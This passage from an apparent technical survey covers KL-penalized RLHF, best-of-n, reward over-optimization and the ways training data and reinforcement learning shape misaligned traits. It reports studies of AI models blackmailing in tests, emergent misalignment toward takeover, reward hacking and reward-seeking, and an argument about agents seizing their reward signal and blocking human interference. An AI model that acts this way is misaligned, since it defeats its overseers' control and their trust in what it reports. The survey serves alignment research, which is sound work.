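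Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a predictor would push the world toward whatever is easiest to predict, and dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Training on old text doesn't determine whether a model will behave this way, because the model's predictions never influenced that text. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes a model for taking the influence of its predictions into account.

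They discuss three remedies:

1. **Condition on people ignoring the prediction.** People could commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a quantum random number generator gives a certain result, and then condition on that result. Nobody can manipulate a truly random number, but the model might find it more likely that an AI had hacked the generator. Other AIs might also predict the prediction and act on it.
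2. **Predict the past.** A prediction can't change what has already happened. But the model could treat its own existence as a known fact and predict only pasts that lead to it. It could also expect similar models to make similar predictions, and choose one that would be self-fulfilling for all of them.
3. **Build a predictor that ignores the effects of its predictions.** Predictions can influence people, other AIs and even which questions people ask next, so it is hard to define what the predictor should ignore. Nobody knows how to make training produce such a predictor reliably.

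They conclude that users probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI, benign or malign. This condition is stricter than the AI-author problem requires and uses more of the same budget.

### The simulation worry

The predictor might also assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation, perhaps one run by a future AI to influence its predictions. This is close to Christiano's argument about Solomonoff's prior. Conditioning can't rule out a simulation, because anything that happens in the real world could also happen in one. This possibility sets another limit on how unlikely a request can safely be, and predicting the past doesn't help.

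The best solution would be a predictor that considers only physical cameras in the real world, instead of every process that could have produced its data. Hubinger and colleagues didn't know how to guarantee this through training, and expected that developers would have to inspect the model's internal workings. The people in the predicted world pose a less serious version of the problem. If a company asked a model to simulate an interview with Bill Gates and ran its business on the answers, the simulated Gates might work out what was happening and change his answers.

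### Changing what a model reads about AI

If a model predicts what an AI would do from its training text about AIs, changing that text should change its behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the total. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news reports, research papers and stories. In one set of documents, AIs in high-stakes situations took misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers. In the other, they took aligned actions.

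The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 situations. In one of these, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
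|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The questions without matching documents are the better test. Each of the other questions had about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations, so a model could do well by remembering what it had read. On the questions without matching documents, stories about misaligned AIs had no effect, while stories about aligned AIs reduced misaligned choices by 34 percentage points.

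Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AIs in such situations presumably has to infer how to act from the behavior of people and fictional characters. A forum reply to *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that removing text about AI could also have harmful indirect effects.

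Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, the stage that turns a predictor into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AIs. But the model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to remove. If post-training simply conditioned the base measure on good behavior, one would expect the model that started out worse to stay worse.

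The aligned documents worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout pretraining. These figures are for a different prompt setting. The documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

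The study tested small models on two-choice questions, with one training run per condition and no reinforcement learning. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind the study, now thinks reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and is studying whether good starting tendencies survive it. In related work, Young describes training a much larger model, Nemotron 120B, on documents in which AIs misbehave only after a special marker, which let the researchers control where misalignment generalized.

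Anthropic has blamed pretraining text for Claude's use of blackmail in tests. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as tracing the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic reports that training on stories about admirable AIs, and on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, was surprisingly effective against such behavior. But a small set of chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of blackmail to zero. Developers can therefore fix the problem without changing the text about AI in a model's training data, and the success of the stories doesn't prove that older stories caused it.

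### Are trained assistants still conditioned predictors?

Hubinger and colleagues' advice applies to today's assistants only if they are still predictors after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this is roughly true. They say pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. In the strictest version of this view, post-training is conditioning. Each training example is evidence about who is speaking, and characters who would have given the answer in the example become more likely.

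In a surprising result called emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user may go on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This happens because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on sabotage makes malicious characters more likely. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broader misalignment doesn't appear.

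*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Its rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions fell to 0.1%, but when they added a coding-related instruction, the rate was substantial on two of the questions. The good examples seem to have made the malicious character unlikely in ordinary conversation, while a reminder of the original training data made it likely again. A low rate over one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the next prompt, as with Venn's overlapping groups.

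The evidence on how pretraining affects emergent misalignment is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about aligned AIs didn't prevent it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) varied the share of misaligned data in the pretraining of a small artificial system. This made little difference to how far misalignment spread from easy tasks, but for a hard task, a measure of the spread relative to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

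Marks and colleagues think that the strict version of their view goes too far. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads means a simple problem about dice, and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave each result about 50%.

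A pure predictor of coin flips has no reason to do this. One explanation is that post-training taught the model to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. The model would then have the same fault as a policy conditioned on high return, which expects good luck along with good choices. Marks and colleagues also consider that the Assistant's traits might leak into other text, or that the model might have preferences of its own. A small share of the features inside post-trained models, under 1% in one study, is absent from the original pre-trained models, which is also evidence against the strict view.

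*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models predict human behavior slightly worse than their base models do. The gap grew over successive generations of the Qwen models, even as the base models improved. This is compatible with the conditioning view, since an AI assistant is a different character from the average person. A designer who wants a base measure that matches human behavior should probably start from the base model.

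Hubinger returned to the AI-author problem in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone causes catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%, because larger models have continued to behave like predictors. But the problem returns when developers train for ability. Training first favors characters based on ordinary fictional AIs, because a weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence. As the model gets better at this, training increasingly favors its guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Some of those characters would be misaligned and good at hiding it.

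A commenter on the essay objected that pretraining data contain no real superintelligence, so a model's guess at one would probably sound clever without being very capable. Misaligned characters would then stay at about human level and be easy to catch. Hubinger replied that the change would be gradual and developers will apply a great deal of selection. He thinks the crude misbehavior seen so far suggests that training hasn't yet conditioned the characters on much ability. A LessWrong reply to *The persona selection model* says large amounts of reinforcement learning could instead distort the existing character without selecting a new one.

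## Training language models against a base model, 2019 to 2026

Developers rarely condition a language model on an outcome exactly. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since 2019, this training has commonly included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the base policy. With the penalty, the best possible result of training is a reweighted version of the base policy, so this kind of training is closely related to outcome conditioning.

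### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base policy writes text x, π(x) the probability that the trained model does, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

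average of r(x) under π − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here β sets how much extra reward justifies a given move away from the base policy. To find the best π, define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. With this in place of r(x), the quantity to maximize becomes

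β log Z − β × D(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the exponential reweighting of the base policy.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no text can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. This ratio bound is loose, at about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05.

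In the sales example, suppose that a plan's reward is its chance of reaching the target, 0.02 for honest plans and 0.90 for fraud. The optimum for different values of β is:

| β | Share of fraudulent plans | Chance of reaching the target | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 2.2% | 0.0007 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.58% | 2.5% | 0.005 nats |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 8.6% | 0.25 nats |
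| 0.1 | 87% | 78% | 5.6 nats |

Halving β squares the factor by which the odds of fraud increase, because β divides the exponent. A developer who lowered β gradually would see little fraud until quite late.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π\* is Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and e^(r(x)/β) as the evidence. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarization and other tasks, where models trained only for reward became repetitive and less fluent.

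If a requirement is pass-or-fail, such as a rule that a chatbot must never curse, the Bayesian update can be ordinary conditioning. Korbak and colleagues add that the Bayesian view separates two ways a developer can fail. The developer can choose the wrong target distribution, or choose the right one and train a model that doesn't match it.

They also attribute RLHF's success more to the KL penalty than to reward maximization. Their evidence is that maximizing reward alone damages models, while methods that pull a model toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, since several later recipes have dropped the penalty and still produced good models.

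They did not explain why reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π\* predicts this in the simple case where rewards under the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence.

### Best-of-n sampling

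A developer can also leave the model alone and select among its answers. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. To see how far this moves the distribution, label each possible answer with u, the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. Under the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a density of n × u^(n−1), because any of the n draws could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average works out to −1/n, so

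KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

If some answers tie, the divergence is lower, so the formula is an upper bound in general. It gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The density is never more than n, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, so the same cost bound applies to both, but only the quantilizer has a sharp cutoff. With n = 100, best-of-n picks an answer from the top 1% about 63% of the time and from the top 5% about 99% of the time. If fraud ranks highest in the sales example, the best of 100 plans is fraudulent 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer. With n = 1,000, the figures are 63% and 100%.

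Drawing more samples eventually makes best-of-n worse if the reward model makes mistakes. Suppose that one answer in a million is worthless but gets the highest score. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is the worthless kind about once in 10,000 tries, while the highest-scoring of 10 million nearly always is. Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n can do well with a carefully chosen n but gets worse as n grows beyond that.

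### Filtering one token at a time

Selection can also happen while the model is generating text. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies hard conditioning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each candidate token, a classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues with it. The method removes every candidate whose estimate is below a threshold c and samples from the rest in their original proportions.

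With perfect estimates, the filtered model is on average at least as safe as the base policy, and the filter rarely interferes with answers that were already safe. If the base policy is safe 90% of the time on every prompt and c is 0.1, the filter interferes with at most 1.2% of the base policy's safe answers.

Einbinder and colleagues compare how estimation errors affect exponential reweighting and the filter. Exponential reweighting puts every error into an exponent. If estimates can be off by 0.1 and the reweighting multiplies them by 20, errors can move up to 76% of the probability to the wrong tokens. The filter makes mistakes only if some token's true value is within 0.1 of the threshold. It does worse when many tokens are close to the threshold, so neither method is more robust in every case.

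### Over-optimization

Both best-of-n and RLHF rely on a proxy reward. Leo Gao and colleagues measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

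With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, the true score followed these curves:

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. These experiments used old models, so their constants are of little use today, but the results gave developers a reason to watch the divergence during training.

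One possible explanation for the decline is that a few of the proxy's errors are enormous. Ordinary random error doesn't explain it. If the true value of an answer and the proxy's error are independent and both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score always raises the true value by a fixed share of the gain in proxy score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Wealth is a familiar example, since one billionaire can account for most of the money in a town. The argument goes as follows:

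1. Let p be the base policy's probability of writing an answer whose reward is above some very high level t.
2. Construct a new policy that writes such answers with probability c/t, for some number c, and keeps everything else in proportion.
3. These answers add about c/t × t = c or more to the average reward.
4. The KL divergence is roughly c/t × log((c/t)/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.
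5. The average reward can therefore be as high as one likes while the divergence is as small as one likes.

Only a share c/t of the answers changes, and this share also shrinks toward zero. If the high rewards come from errors and true value isn't itself heavy-tailed, the new policy is no more useful than the base policy.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. Rewards above a million then have a base probability of one in 10¹⁸. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 answers gains at least 100 in average reward, at a divergence of only 0.003 nats. If the chance of a reward above x were e^(−x), which isn't heavy-tailed, the same change would require a divergence of about 100 nats.

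Exponential reweighting also fails here. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy for training to approach. Hard conditioning doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, conditioning on an ever higher reward brings the expected true value back to the base policy's. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

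They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards for Llama's texts looked normally distributed. Only Starling's scores for random strings left it unclear whether the tail was heavy. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found none that would help an optimizer much. Writing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and the KL divergence from the base model by 13 nats.

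The theorem therefore describes a possible danger more than a current one, and capping the reward removes it. The policies it describes exist mathematically, but training may never find them, because a model can't be rewarded for a one-in-10¹⁸ answer it never writes. Still, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works despite imperfect rewards. That seems right, because the penalty's success depends on how the reward's errors are distributed.

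### Chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence is so forgiving here because it takes the logarithm of the change in probability. The chi-squared divergence uses the square:

χ²(Q ‖ P) = average under P of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)²

In the example with the one-in-10¹⁸ answers, the KL divergence is 0.003 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion. The chi-squared divergence also directly limits the damage from errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from P to Q can raise the proxy's average error by at most the standard deviation of the error under P times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If that divergence is 1, the average error rises by at most one standard deviation. A designer can estimate the standard deviation from samples of the base policy, but the samples could miss very rare, very large errors.

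Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a theory of reward hacking on the same divergence. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. The correlation breaks down once an agent optimizes for speed, and commutes get longer than under the base policy.

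The definition makes the choice of base measure explicit, since the same reward can be a good proxy under one base policy and a bad one under another. It also implies that maximizing the proxy minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each situation instead of how they choose actions within it. On a mountain road, a slight change in steering can take a car over the edge, so two policies with similar actions may end up in very different places. Vanessa Kosoy's version of the quantilizer limits the same quantity. In four realistic simulations (traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and RLHF), this kind of penalty led to higher true reward than a penalty on actions. The chi-squared version was also less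 sensitive than the KL version to the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues' objection to the KL divergence applies to both ways of comparing policies, so the divergence has to change too.

### How much the penalty restrains a model

A forum post from May 2025, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, asks whether such penalties explain why language models rarely behave like Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. Its author thinks bizarre solutions were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are much less common in language models. The post reviews training methods introduced between 1983 and 2024 and finds a trend toward limiting how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. Under such a method, a model that has learned to carry someone out of a burning building through the front door won't suddenly blow up the building, unless similar tactics have already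 worked for it.

However, limiting each update doesn't limit the total change over training. If each update can raise a probability by at most 20%, 100 updates can raise it by a factor of more than 80 million. Only a penalty measured from a fixed base policy restrains the total change.

A commenter on the post doubts that even this restrains much. The commenter thinks the penalty keeps a model's sentences natural but has little effect on its plans, so the model may produce fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. A simple calculation supports this view. If the base policy cheats on one task in 1,000, a model that always cheats, and otherwise writes as the base policy would when cheating, has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.35. If cheating raises the reward from 0 to 1, the model still gains about 0.65 after the penalty.

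That value of β, 0.05, comes from the open-instruct training code, which keeps it fixed, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. The original code from 2019 instead adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when below. TRL, a popular training library, later deleted its version of this adjustment method.

Other developers have removed the penalty altogether. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a training recipe that omits it. They argued that the restriction isn't needed because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. Mistral also omitted the penalty when training its Magistral models that year, partly to avoid keeping a copy of the base policy.

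### Closeness without a penalty

A model trained without the penalty can still stay close to its base policy. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Both did about equally well on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task. Of the many policies that solve the task, reinforcement learning tended to find those closest to the base policy, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and only changes how often the model gives them.

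Outcome conditioning is therefore a better model of current training than one would expect from the missing penalty. The base policy conditioned on passing a test is the closest to the base policy of all the policies that always pass. But if cheating passes the test, this policy cheats as often as the base policy does among its passing attempts, so this kind of closeness doesn't protect against a bad test. The changes from training also tend to be concentrated in a small fraction of tokens, which may be enough to switch the model from one plan to another.

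Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base policy lacks. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly doesn't. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Training seemed to make the models find known solutions more reliably but lose some rarer ones, as one would expect from conditioning with a limited number of samples.

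A team at Nvidia replied later that year with much longer training on more varied tasks. On many tasks, their trained model did better than its base model however many attempts both were given, including some tasks where the base model never succeeded. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the base policy with a recent version of the model, so the penalty did not keep the model close to where it started.

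The two results are compatible. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so "lacking an ability" usually means that success is too rare to observe. If a solution takes ten steps and the base policy gets each one right one time in ten, it will solve the problem once in 10 billion attempts. Training on easier problems can make each step more reliable until the full solution starts to appear, and training can then reinforce it directly. The same process could make a harmful strategy common even if testers never saw it in the base policy.

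### Unsafe answers that resemble the base model

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that closeness to the base policy, which a KL penalty encourages, can be a warning sign. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model writes out how a safety policy applies to a request, and a second model learns to imitate this reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models this way, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using seven reasoning models as teachers.

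The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, often after what looked like proper reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also had a lower average KL divergence from the original model than the safe ones. Training seems to have added a safer way of answering without removing the old one, as one would expect if it mainly changed how often the models gave each kind of answer.

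From eight candidate answers, Pathmanathan and Huang kept the one whose internal representation was least similar to the original model's. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three safety tests, and by 22% to 48% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test.

The evidence is a correlation in fairly small models. The training method, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, may have kept the models close to where they started. Most of the "base" models had already been through ordinary assistant training, so the unsafe answers may not come from pretraining. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who uses KL divergence as a measure of safety, because penalizing distance from the base model would favor the answers that this method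 rejects. The base policy may also be wrong about how people would behave, as Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024.

### Which traits spread during training

Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let s(x) measure how strongly a text shows some trait, and let ω(x) be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1, so the average level of the trait changes by

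average of ω(x) × s(x) − average of s(x) = covariance of ω and s

with both averages taken before the update. A trait becomes more common if the texts that show it gain probability, whether or not the trait caused them to score well. Biology offers a similar case. Long tails help male widowbirds to attract mates, because females take a long tail as a sign of fitness, but artificially lengthening the tail doesn't make a bird any fitter.

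Outcome conditioning is a special case in which ω is 1/P(O) for successful texts and 0 for the rest. If s is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the covariance is P(fraud | O) − P(fraud). In the original sales example, this is 4.3% minus 0.1%, or 4.2 percentage points.

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right during training, from 10% to 90%, then measured how often a wrong hint changed the model's answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The equation closely tracked the change.

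It is debatable whether this trait was reinforced only because it accompanied others that raised the reward. A model that is bad at arithmetic and guesses correctly only a quarter of the time does better by copying a hint that is right half the time. Following hints therefore raised the model's average reward, even though the reward wasn't defined in terms of hints.

A trait with zero probability can't spread in this way, and a very rare one is unlikely to. Each of these training runs used 1,600 questions with eight answers per question, or 12,800 answers. If one answer in a million showed some trait, the chance of its appearing at least once in a run would be 1.3%. But a neural network's outputs aren't independent of each other. Training on insecure code made models express malicious wishes in answers to unrelated questions, although no training example contained such wishes. A low base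 rate therefore protects less well in a trained network than in exact conditioning.

### Seeking reward

Reward-seeking is the trait that most worries safety researchers in this context. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model hacks its reward if it scores well through actions its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward if it reasons about what would score well and acts on that reasoning. The boat that circled to hit the same targets hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to fake a test result only because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

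*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simple mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would take over. In the model, an AI can learn separate tricks for each training task or reason about the reward, which works across many tasks. Reward-seeking starts out very rare, but it takes over once training includes enough different tasks, provided it scores better at first and carries over to new tasks better than the tricks do. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. A lower base rate therefore delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. The post warns against taking the details seriously, because the model assumes much of what drives the result.

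Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training favors behaviors that are already common in the starting model. These behaviors turn up in more of the model's attempts, so they have more chances to earn a reward. Developers might then get more benefit from making good behavior common before reinforcement learning begins than from trying to correct bad behavior afterward.

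In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure each one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that disputes about these pressures have so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward, which agrees with the simple model.

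The evidence from larger models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a forum post by vigji (2026), describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji reports that the effect didn't appear. The two models differ in both base policy and training, so we can't tell from the failed replication which of these made the difference.

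## When the base policy is itself a guess about people, 2024 to 2026

A KL penalty keeps a trained model close to its base policy, but the base policy is only a prediction of what people would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable optimizer can exploit the difference between that prediction and what people would actually do. The trusted policy is that of the people in the training data, who are trusted only to avoid the particular disasters that worry the developers. A model that imitates them gives some probability to actions they would never take, because its training data doesn't include enough of their behavior to rule those actions out.

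### Why closeness to the imitator isn't enough

Suppose a trusted coin always lands tails, and an imitator gives tails a probability of 99% and heads 1%. The KL divergence of the trusted coin from the imitator is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so by this measure the imitation is very good. An optimizer that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the trusted coin, because the optimizer sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does. Cohen and colleagues use an example like this to show that KL divergences don't add up the way distances do, since two policies can both have a small divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other.

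Training an imitator limits D(trusted ‖ imitator) but not D(imitator ‖ trusted). A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many models of a person, weighted by its credence in each. If the correct model starts with weight w, the average gives every sequence of actions at least w times its true probability. D(trusted ‖ imitator) is therefore at most log(1/w), however long the sequence is. If w is one in a million, this limit is 13.8 nats.

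Developers want to limit D(agent ‖ trusted), but they can calculate only D(agent ‖ imitator). Suppose a sales manager would never commit fraud, but the imitator gives her a 0.1% chance of doing so. An agent that always commits fraud can then have a divergence of as little as 6.9 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the manager is infinite.

### Little constraint after a new event

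The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that predicts people's actions with Solomonoff's prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Trusted people take the first actions, then an agent takes over and tries to maximize a utility function U. Let E be a simple kind of event that now happens for the first time. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

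For any target v below the highest utility the agent could expect, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy has an expected utility above v and a KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, of at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v × p) + d bits

Here p is the probability that the ideal predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant that covers the code for a search program. The search uses v × p to decide when to stop, and one can adjust v slightly to make this number simpler. The proof has five steps:

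1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to a policy that pursues U. This takes at most Δ extra bits, so the second program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Since every program has such a partner, the switching programs together have at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total credence when E happens.
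5. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

The agent acts as the imitator would if it conditioned on the hypothesis that people turn into optimizers after E. The selection strength is at most Δ bits. It doesn't matter how safe the people were, because nothing they did before E is evidence against this hypothesis.

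The Δ bits count against the agent's budget only once. If Δ were 200 bits, the average over the next million actions would be 0.0002 bits per action. The agent can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, which uses almost none of its budget and leaves the rest for afterward.

Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that maximize the sum of their rewards, a utility function with a very short program. If such an agent can get close to the maximum only by taking control of its reward signal and preventing people from interfering, any lifetime KL limit above Δ would allow this policy. The theorem doesn't show that such a plan would work or that training would find it.

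The chi-squared penalties proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues might exclude more of these policies, because the same argument only bounds the chi-squared divergence by about 2^Δ. But these penalties would also measure distance from the imitator, so the optimizer that copies the imitator's coin would have a divergence of zero and still produce heads.

### Why more data helps so slowly

Cohen and colleagues argue that more training data does little to make a looser limit safe, even though it brings the imitator closer to the people it imitates. They say more data affects the bound mainly by making some events familiar, so that the simplest new event takes more bits to describe. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

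The proof relies on the fact that reaching time step T is always a new event, and some very large values of T have short descriptions. For example, an agent passes a power of two every time its age doubles. Ignoring a small overhead, writing down the exponent takes 6 bits after 2^40 steps (about a trillion) and 7 bits after a trillion times as many. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

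Switching to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event, would make things worse. It depends on how much probability an optimizer moves, regardless of how unlikely the new action was before. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could commit fraud 1% of the time even if its base policy was a perfect copy of a manager who never would. A finite KL limit would prevent this, because the agent could not take any action that had zero probability under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the agent's utility become more likely.

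### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an optimizer could exploit a real language model in a similar way. Their base policy was the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B without assistant training. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward.

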